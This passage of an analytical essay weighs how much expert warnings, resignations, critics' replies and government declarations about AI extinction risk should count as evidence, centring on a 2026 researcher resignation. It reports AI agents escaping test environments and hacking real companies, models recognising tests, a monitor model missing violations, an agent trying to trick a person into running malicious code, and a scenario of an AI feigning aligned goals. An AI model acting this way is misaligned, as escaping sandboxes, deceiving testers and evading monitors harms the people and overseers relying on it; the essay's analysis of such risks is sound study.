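The larger survey suggests that exposure makes less difference than either side might expect. In the AI Impacts data, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than people who had thought little about them. The gap should be wide if exposure is winning over many people, or if the danger is plain to anyone who looks into it. The amount of thought is a crude measure of exposure, though, because optimists think about these impacts too and may never read about AI safety.

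Familiarity with the technology is different from familiarity with the arguments about its risks. A person can know how to train a large model without having heard the argument that such models might escape human control, or know that argument well without having trained a model. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL team's conclusion that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, meaning that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. A survey that asked about only one kind of familiarity would miss part of what makes an opinion informed.

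### Who becomes an AI researcher?

Selection begins when students choose a field, long before anyone is surveyed. Students who expect little from AI tend to choose other subjects, so the field fills up with people who think AI could become powerful. Students who expect it to be disastrous may refuse to build it, which leaves the field less worried. Some of them go into AI safety instead, and a few of these are among the authors AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said that smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which suggests that safety researchers made up at most about a tenth of them.

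The salaries and reputations of people who stay in AI depend on the work being worthwhile. Anonymity protects these researchers from colleagues' disapproval but doesn't remove their wish to think well of their careers. As with Hinton and Bengio, a 10% estimate from them is therefore stronger evidence of risk than the same figure from somebody whose job exists because of the risk. Self-selection pushes the two groups in different directions, so neither the median of 25% among the 59 leaders nor the 5% or 10% among AI researchers shows what equally informed people with no stake would say.

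The mean was 16.2% and the median 5%, so a minority gave far higher figures than the rest. As with effective altruists, this wide spread suggests that people aren't simply copying one another's numbers, though they may still share the same mistakes.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. Like the signers of the 2025 call for a ban, they may have had reasons other than the risk of extinction. The result appeared weeks after Coxon's resignation was widely reported. Any researcher who answered after the resignation could have been reacting to the same few colleagues as everyone else, even when answering in complete privacy.

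## Did the warnings of 2026 spread by copying?

Coxon's colleagues responded in public within hours and could read one another's responses, so they could easily have copied one another. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, warning that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He added that he had heard executives and senior researchers express this fear in private, although they use milder words with the press. *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published two days later by the news site Zeteo, collected warnings from nine AI experts, including Coxon.

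### Seven people who agreed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He agreed with Coxon 83 minutes after the post he quoted, and others soon followed. The exact times below come from Zeteo's copies of the posts. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Samuel Marks's thread, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's statement.

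| Speaker | Time after Coxon's post | Responding to | What they affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 1 hour 23 minutes | Coxon | AI could kill all humans, with a chance above 10% within a decade |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 4 hours 38 minutes | Hubinger | AI could go badly for humanity in several ways |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Overnight | Coxon | AI developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad |
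| Anna Wang, Anthropic | 16 hours 11 minutes | Coxon | Coxon's view is common among her peers, and no viable plan exists for self-improving AI |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | 21 hours 20 minutes | Another user of X | He and his colleagues are frightened, and this isn't marketing |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | Within three days | Coxon | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
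| Paul Christiano, former US government AI safety official | Within two days | Coxon's warning | There is a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon |

Zeteo presented its nine experts as warning that AI could kill everyone very soon, but Wolfe had written that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. This difference is mild evidence against copying, since people who copy a claim tend to repeat all of it.

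Several of these posts mainly report what colleagues believe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, thinks Coxon can testify to what is commonly believed at the two companies, but that some of his claims about AI itself are speculative or outside his expertise. If seven colleagues confirm that the staff are worried, that is good evidence of the worry, but it supports the claim that AI will kill people only as far as their reasons do.

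Nine posts also can't show how common the view is. If the leading companies employed 10,000 people and only one in a thousand held it, that would still be ten people, enough to write all nine. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He accepts that a substantial group of laboratory staff think as Coxon does, but isn't sure they are a majority.

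### Four explanations

The replies could be an information cascade. People may instead have already held the view and spoken once they had company, like the researchers in the threshold model, or they may have reacted separately to the same events. The last possibility is fashion, in which people voice a concern while it attracts attention and drop it afterwards.

Several events that summer could have prompted their warnings. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. One of the targets was the AI company Hugging Face. AI was also improving quickly. According to Nolan, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models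 and told them it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

| Test | Cascade | Release of held views | New evidence | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier statements | Little or no concern | The same concern | Less concern before the summer | Concern only when it was popular |
| Reasons people give | Other people's judgement | Old reasons | Recent incidents or progress | Whatever others are saying |
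| Willingness to pay a price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Agreement across fields | Only after hearing the others | At any time | Soon after the evidence | When the subject is popular |
| Response to contrary news | Quick doubt | Little change | Doubt, if the news weakens the evidence | Little change until attention moves on |
| Visible dissent | Rare | Possible | Possible | Rare |

A test helps tell the explanations apart only where the entries in its row differ. Earlier statements do this best, while willingness to make sacrifices only separates fashion from the rest. More than one explanation can be right, because new evidence could have worried people who then waited for somebody else to speak first.

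### What they had said before September

A cascade starting with Coxon would be odd, because in the queue models people defer to somebody who may know more than they do. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on training models, whereas Hubinger runs its alignment research. Hubinger had little to learn about the danger from Coxon's post, and 83 minutes is a short time to form a new view on human extinction.

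Others in the table had also held their views before September. Turner had left DeepMind in June and described preventing such a catastrophe as "literally my day job". Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, and his 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that most humans would die was higher than the figure Hubinger gave. Wang described a common sentiment among her peers, which she presumably knew from earlier conversations.

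Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. (Nolan gives the number as more than 1,300.) The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Asking for such tools commits a person to less than Coxon's warning does, but the letter shows that many employees were uneasy six weeks before he resigned.

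These earlier statements make release a much better explanation than a September cascade. They also make the warnings less informative. A reader who already knows how many researchers expressed this worry in AI Impacts' 2024 survey should not be surprised that nine people in the industry share it. A reader who thought the alarm came only from outsiders and executives learns more, mostly about the staff.

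The clustering of the posts is also weak evidence of copying, because people may have planned some of it. Lambert says Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert also suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the news. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic coordination with the media, not a mass political campaign, since nobody involved seems to have expected the posts to spread so widely.

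### Could they have copied one another earlier?

People who already held a view in September may still have absorbed it from colleagues years before, and their earlier statements can't rule that out. Lambert suspects something like this happens. He writes that many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy", and that anybody who lives in such an environment will end up with a distorted understanding of technical progress.

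Lambert mainly disputes claims about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. Many staff expect it to speed up progress until people can no longer monitor the technology. Lambert argues that human decisions and how resources are allocated will still slow progress, and that models with superhuman ability in mathematics and software engineering remain weak in intuition and creativity. He expects AI agents to help research a good deal, but not to remove these limits. He also suggests that insiders might overrate the process because many of them bet on AI early, and their repeated success has made them too confident about what comes next.

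The same history gives a reader some reason to trust the employees, since Lambert concedes that they forecast AI's abilities better than he could have. His evidence about their culture is partly secondhand, because he cites an impression common among his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Friends who talk to one another can share a mistaken picture of a company, just as its staff can share a mistaken picture of AI. Still, he identifies an influence that the posts can't reveal. Employees may each have good reasons but have learned from the same colleagues which reasons to find convincing.

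Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be because the danger becomes clearer to people who see more unreleased systems, or because worried people joined early and then promoted others who thought as they did.

### The incidents as shared evidence

Six of the seven were responding directly to Coxon or Hubinger, but this doesn't show whether they had just adopted their view or had long held it. People on X often quote a post to reply to it, so people in either position would have done the same. The reasons the seven gave are more informative.

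Nolan reports that Marks pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon also mentioned the hacking. He added that models knowing when researchers are testing them was now "just a daily fact" of the work, which makes safety tests harder to trust.

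These statements support the explanation that new evidence prompted the warnings, at least for some speakers. Christiano is the clearest case. His 2023 estimate covered the ten years after somebody built powerful AI, but in 2026 he was worried about the very near term. Hinton's estimate hardly changed between 2023 and September 2026, so his agreement isn't evidence that the summer's events changed his mind.

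Shared evidence also limits how much the agreement adds, as it does for Dietrich and List's jurors. If the break-outs double the odds that the risk is serious, a reader who has already taken them into account shouldn't double the odds again for Marks and again for Coxon. Both have worked with such systems, though, so their interpretation of the incidents can still help readers who doubt their own.

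The incidents are also open to a different reading. The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, set out a narrower one. An AI agent, as he describes it, is an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. He argues that the agents behind the summer's attacks had four unusual features:

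- They had tools and information for computer hacking.
- Their developers had removed the guardrails from the underlying model.
- Few or no checks limited which actions the program would carry out.
- They ran for long periods without supervision, and their programming told them never to give up.

Newport contrasts them with the coding agents that millions of developers use every day. OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of such agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. Newport concludes that companies could stop building the dangerous type and lose almost no revenue. He doubts that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human survival, though he expects them to do serious harm.

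If Newport is right, the break-outs are evidence of what happens when developers remove the safeguards, and weaker evidence that ordinary AI is escaping control. But people who fear extinction mostly worry about future systems, which companies may build with more autonomy, so his reading weakens the argument from the incidents to extinction without refuting the concern. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan also disputes what the incidents showed.

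Hubinger and Wang added evidence that outsiders couldn't easily get. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. He would almost certainly know about such a plan, so his statement is strong evidence that Anthropic has none. Wang, who had also worked at DeepMind, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks from self-improving AI. The lack of a plan matters only if developers build such systems and the systems need one, so it supports only one premise of the argument for extinction.

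In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Axios' editors called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but took them seriously because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly alarmed over several months and could see models that the public couldn't. But if those people were describing the same few models, their accounts are closer to one observation than to dozens.

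### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to make them more valuable because he had accused OpenAI too.

Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity. If one in 50 sincere believers would resign without the shares, but only one in 5,000 pretenders would, the resignation multiplies the odds that Coxon is sincere by 100. But a person who had adopted the belief from colleagues would be as willing to resign as one who had worked it out alone, so the resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two possibilities. The cost test therefore can't distinguish a cascade from independent judgement.

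The employees who stayed gave up less. Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, but that sacrifice is hypothetical. Zeteo's editors asked whether he and his colleagues would give up their equity once Anthropic sold shares to the public.

Speaking out may still have annoyed their employers. Before the warnings spread, the companies were already alarmed by public dislike of AI and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). At Anthropic the risk was probably small, since the company was itself planning to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The same report covers video testimonies that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected from current and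 former laboratory staff later in September. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Some participants said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, so concern may still have been unfashionable in those workplaces. But Palisade gathered the testimonies for a campaign, so they can't show how many staff disagreed.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

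Copying is a less likely explanation when people from separate fields reach the same conclusion by different routes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to worry about AI through their work on neural networks, long after they had made their names. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton had thought general AI was decades away and shortened his estimate in 2023. According to Alexander, Bengio said that year that he regretted his life's work. Neither can have copied Coxon, and both took a different route from people who entered AI because they feared it. But they were not entirely independent of each other, since they were colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, while watching the same chatbots improve and hearing many of the same arguments.

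Yann LeCun followed almost the same route but isn't worried. He has argued for years that making language models larger won't produce human-level intelligence, and that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, so intelligent machines need not have it. The usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that an AI could find power useful without wanting it for its own sake. The agents that hacked real companies during tests lend this reply some support, though according to Newport, people had equipped them for hacking and told them to persist.

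LeCun's dissent makes Hinton's and Bengio's agreement more informative, because it shows that success with neural networks doesn't automatically lead to alarm. But the dissent must be counted too. If all three judged independently and were each right 60% of the time, two votes to one would multiply the odds that the endorsers are right by 1.5, whereas counting only the two endorsers would multiply them by 2.25.

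Agreement from a different discipline can still be secondhand. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist, but he published this warning jointly with computer scientists, so his name on it is evidence that an expert on human judgement found their case credible, not a separate warning. They also noted a lack of consensus about how such risks arise, which limits how much they can have agreed on.

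### When public attention moved elsewhere

The year before the warnings was a natural test of how worried researchers respond to contrary news. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 after much hype. Many people found it disappointing, and talk of an AI bubble grew. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes these developments as a setback for people worried about AI, but its title indicates that they kept their view.

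If the warnings had spread through a simple information cascade, the people in it should have wavered after GPT-5 disappointed. Their steadiness counts against a cascade, but it could have come either from good evidence of their own or from having friends and careers tied to the belief. GPT-5 was also a mild test, because a disappointing model is evidence that dangerous AI will take longer to arrive and hardly bears on whether people could control it.

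Public attention was also moving elsewhere. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), a podcast page from March, observes that people had started using AI at work and to plan birthday parties, and had stopped discussing the end of the world. It names Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as someone who had not moved on. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) similarly complains that political decisions now followed the opportunities of AI more than its risks, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. People who kept warning when the subject was unpopular were not simply following a fashion among the general public, but concern may have stayed fashionable within their own circles.

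Fashion explains why the warnings drew large audiences better than it explains why people gave them. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. Coxon's post had more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the public had changed more than the message. Most Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 77% were worried about rising electricity prices. An audience that already disliked the industry was readier to spread a warning about it. Lichtenberg also points out that the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right.

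Public resignations had also become common. In the week Sharma left, according to Tech Brew (2026), at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly, for different reasons. Sharma wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, while Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Counting every such resignation as an endorsement of AI risk concern would therefore have included one over advertising.

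Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that civilisation has survived every technological apocalypse people have predicted, and that such predictions spread in similar ways. If people predict doom whether or not a new technology is dangerous, then alarm about AI has a likelihood ratio near 1, however many people share it. But the article also says that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, so the pattern is a reason to discount the alarm but can't refute the argument behind it.

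### The critics' case

Critics spoke up quickly, and a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning within days, which counts against a cascade across the whole field. This dissent is weaker evidence against a cascade within the companies, because Marcus, Ball and Pinker all work outside them and would lose little by disagreeing with their staff. Zeteo listed only people who agreed with Coxon, so its list left out any employee who thought he was wrong.

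Marcus published his reply on 10 September, after Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper he feared that AI will make itself more intelligent. Marcus defends Coxon against false attacks on his career and character, but calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies. He thinks these scenarios make things worse by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Marcus had taken the same position three years earlier, when he signed the call for a six-month pause but declined to sign the sentence about extinction. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why anybody who really believed in the risk would work on AI.

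Marks answered that question in September, writing that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A sincere person could stay for those reasons, but someone who didn't believe in the danger could give the same answer. Marcus's question is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence beyond the staff's word, and less of a reason to think that they are lying. Marcus's earlier statements are also consistent with his dissent, so he can't have adopted it in reaction to Coxon.

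In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher set off a panic with claims that were years old, and he is dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from. Most assumed that the people who make a technology must understand it best. Ball thinks the industry has encouraged this assumption for years by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves. He therefore wants to challenge how they frame the debate, and thinks arguing over probabilities misses the point. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert.

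Ball allows for sincere belief, so evidence that the staff gave up money or spoke reluctantly doesn't answer him. His account of where the belief came from is weaker. The earlier warnings he lists include a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking's public remarks and a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. None of these people ran an AI company, so the industry may have spread the story and profited from it but can't have invented all of it. Ball's point that the claims were old also fits a release of existing views better than a September cascade.

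The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the argument itself. In September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he accepted that AI has real dangers but thought that "doomerism" might be counterproductive. He was declining a public debate with Alexander because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth. In November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he attacked *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had co-written the year before. In one of its endings, an AI pretends to share human goals and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everybody with a dozen biological weapons. Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker thinks that estimate is absurd and says it makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

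A detailed story is always less probable than the general outcome it illustrates, so doubts about the biological weapons should lower Alexander's estimate only a little. Pinker's broader argument challenges more of the estimate. He holds that worried people treat intelligence as a single quantity that could grow from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so a machine could not gain overwhelming power by thinking alone.

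Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the modest premise that each generation of models is more capable than the last and nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human ability. He adds that models better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so their abilities seem to rise together. He also cites occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, and it then improved a great deal.

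That record is a reason to give Pinker's judgement about future abilities less weight, just as Yudkowsky's failed predictions are a reason to be wary of his. It doesn't settle whether more capable systems would turn on people, which progress alone can't show. Pinker's point about experiments still holds despite the failed predictions, because a system that needs to test its plans in the world gives people some chance to notice. Alexander can reply that the break-outs gave people that chance, and that the companies paused some of their tests but then went on to build more powerful models.

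## What does a government's endorsement of AI risk add?

Within days of the September warnings, some members of the US Congress pushed for strict rules against the risk of extinction while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). By the end of November, the British prime minister was asking other countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Few politicians have studied the question themselves, so most must have taken their view from somebody else. But a few governments now test AI models, sometimes before release, and their results can be new evidence.

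### How positions spread between governments

Political scientists call the influence of one government's choices on another's "policy diffusion." The standard account of how it happens is *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), which followed three kinds of antismoking policy through the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with nearby cities, imitated larger ones, and gave in to coercion by state governments. The effect of imitation was shorter-lived than the others.

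| Mechanism | What it might look like in AI policy | What the endorsement adds about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A government sees another country's test results and acts on them | As much as its own reading of the results adds |
| Imitation | A government signs because an admired country signed | A little, if it chooses carefully whom to follow |
| Competition | A government plays down the danger to attract AI companies | Almost nothing, unless it warns in spite of the cost |
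| Coercion | An ally makes cooperation depend on a signature | Nothing |

Even when one government learns from another, it may learn about something other than the danger. A city council could see whether a neighbouring city's restaurants lost customers after a smoking ban, but the evidence that smoking kills came from medical research. Similarly, a government that copies Britain's AI testing institute may have learned only that such an institute is affordable and useful, which it could believe whether it puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% or at zero.

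Gilardi (2010) writes that the evidence is usually too ambiguous to separate learning from competition and imitation as the reason a policy spread. Governments can also agree because they listen to the same people. One theory reviewed in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) traces policy norms to expert communities and international organisations.

Individual politicians and voters also take cues from elites, adopting positions because figures they trust hold them. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*. In another record of the debate, Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker cites Stuart Russell's joke about Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control.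 Russell compared humanity's response to an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation. Counting these peers alongside Amodei and Russell mostly counts the same two people's views twice.

### Summit declarations

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The 28 signatories of the resulting Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they did not mention extinction.

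The declaration's signatories had little test evidence of their own. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute at the same summit, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments would need to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. So the declaration mostly passed on what researchers and companies had told the officials who drafted it.

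A signature is also less informative because refusing a friendly host is awkward. Suppose each invited government had a 95% chance of signing if the risk were serious and a 90% chance if it were not. One signature would then multiply the odds that the risk is serious by only 1.06. Twenty-eight independent signatures would multiply them by about 4.5, roughly as much as Alice's phone call raised the odds of snow. But these governments negotiated a single text after hearing many of the same speakers, so their signatures raise the odds by less than that.

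By the same figures, one refusal would halve the odds, but only if governments refuse because they doubt the danger. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, went there to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as his colleague Michael Kratsios recalled a year later in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The British government complained that the text did too little on national security and gave too little practical clarity on global governance. Three days after the summit, it renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute. Counting refusals as votes against AI risk concern would put the two governments on the same side despite this difference.

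Later texts changed with the politics around them. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 emphasised voluntary measures led by industry, which MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, found close to the Trump administration's framing. The American delegation there rejected global governance of AI outright, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, under the United States' presidency, members of the G20 group of large economies met in North Carolina and produced a text about growth, which the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces. Britain, which presides in 2027, wants a text about control.

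AI became much more capable between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, yet the declarations focused less on its dangers. The change probably reflects who held power and who was hosting, so it is weak evidence that officials had found the danger to be smaller. If the next G20 text is full of warnings, we should be just as cautious about concluding that officials have found the danger to be larger.

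### One report for thirty countries

After Bletchley, the countries that had attended commissioned a joint survey of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain coordinated and Yoshua Bengio chaired. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* records that an early version came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025. Thirty governments therefore share one survey, led by someone most counts of endorsers already include.

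The report is still more informative than a signature, because about a hundred experts examined the evidence and wrote down where they disagreed. In the 2025 edition, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the stakes were high. A government that backs the report has endorsed that range of opinion. The second edition, from February 2026, added that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use.

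A House of Lords Library briefing for peers summarises how, according to the survey's 2025 edition, humans could lose control of AI systems, for instance by no longer supervising them properly. The campaign group PauseAI quotes that briefing on a page about Britain's technology secretary, as part of what it calls a growing consensus. The technology secretary's department houses the institute that helped produce the survey. A reader might count the international report, the parliamentary library and the campaign as three sources, although the same piece of work is behind all of them.

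The same page quotes Stuart Russell telling members of the European Parliament that eight in ten top AI researchers are "convinced" that artificial general intelligence will lead to a loss of control. That claim is far stronger than the survey findings. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment well below 50%. A legislator who relied on the quotation would believe in a consensus that nobody has measured.

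Comparing texts can reveal this kind of borrowing. The peer who quoted Amodei's figure also took the phrase "global priority" from the 2023 extinction sentence, and argued that AI should be *the* global priority. A shared phrase is good evidence of a shared source. But officials usually rewrite what their advisers give them, so different wording does little to show that two statements have separate sources.

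### Four hundred lawmakers and one briefing

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* is the home page of a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, along with the British prime minister's office, since November 2024. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. (The 400 include Americans and Germans, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a success rate.)

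ControlAI writes that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, and that its British supporters signed partly because they had received thousands of messages from the public. Many of these endorsers therefore learned about the danger from the group that then asked them to endorse its campaign.

Suppose that a good presentation persuades 40% of the lawmakers who hear it to sign, and a poor one persuades 10%. Suppose also that campaigners give a good presentation 60% of the time if the risk is serious and 50% of the time if it is not, because a true claim is a little easier to present well. If about 40% of several hundred lawmakers sign, the presentation was almost certainly good. That multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and another thousand signatures at the same rate would not raise the odds further.

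Some supporters could add more than that, because they have held relevant offices. Viscount Camrose was Britain's minister for AI when the country founded its testing institute, so he had official advice that most of his colleagues lacked. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, calls the possible consequences of superintelligence "catastrophic—even existential". But he left the defence ministry in 2008, long before there was any system that might resemble superintelligence, so his old post is little evidence of how he judges this risk. Anthony Aguirre, whose endorsement appears beside theirs, runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban.

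These lawmakers' support is still useful evidence about whether a law could pass. A group trying to pass one needs votes, so it matters a great deal that 125 British legislators will put their names to a campaign, however they came to their view.

### What Andy Burnham relied on

Burnham's call for human control is easier to trace than most official statements because he named his sources. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he attributes his view to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI laboratories. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis to ask what they were seeing in their research and how concerned they were. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote him a four-page letter dated the next day. At his request, the letter became public on the Monday, when he spoke to a parliamentary committee.

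Its director and research director told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They believed that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, but said they were highly uncertain. Two accounts of the letter, Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) and ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), let us sort its main evidence by origin.

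| Finding in the letter | Where it came from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work per working day, up from half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI | AI is doing more of the work of building AI |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | The same |
| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, an independent evaluator, using internal company data | Progress is speeding up |
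| People read only about 50 of some 100,000 records of AI agents' work that an automatic monitor had flagged | Anthropic | Human supervision is thin |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them | The institute's own tests | Safety tests are becoming less reliable |
| When Astra checked another model's work, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also see that model's written reasoning | The institute's own tests | AI can't yet be trusted to supervise AI |

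A count of endorsers can include Amodei several times this way. He has published his own warnings, a peer has quoted his estimate in Parliament, his company supplied figures for the letter, and he spoke to Burnham directly. The calls and the company figures also gave Burnham better evidence than a public petition could have, because they came from people who see unreleased models. But the same people's warnings in September had already influenced anyone who was following the news.

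Some government advisers have also worked for AI companies. The institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute, and she had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI. Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to a prime minister, helped to prepare the Bletchley summit and has since taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee calls that a clear conflict of interest. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few people understand these systems and nearly all of them have worked with the companies. But a prime minister who agrees with a company may have heard its view both from the company and from an adviser with ties to it.

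The British government contributed the tests in the last two rows. The institute chose what to measure, and the results are not favourable to the company whose model it tested. They also show a limit of the institute's tests, because if Astra usually suspects a test, its good behaviour in one is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being watched is unlikely to do better unwatched. According to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), the institute had in August reported bad behaviour in agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of which tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

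An institute that exists to find dangers in AI has some interest in finding them, and the latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. AI safety researchers raise the same selection problem, and the answer is similar, which is to judge the institute by results that others can repeat. Burnham's own interests were mixed, because he wants AI to bring growth and jobs but also had a reason to look firm. Hackers who had probably used AI had attacked the work and pensions ministry the week before.

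### Washington's accord and the Pentagon's dissent

Two months earlier, on 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The protection against improper access addresses that summer's incidents, in which models broke out of their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

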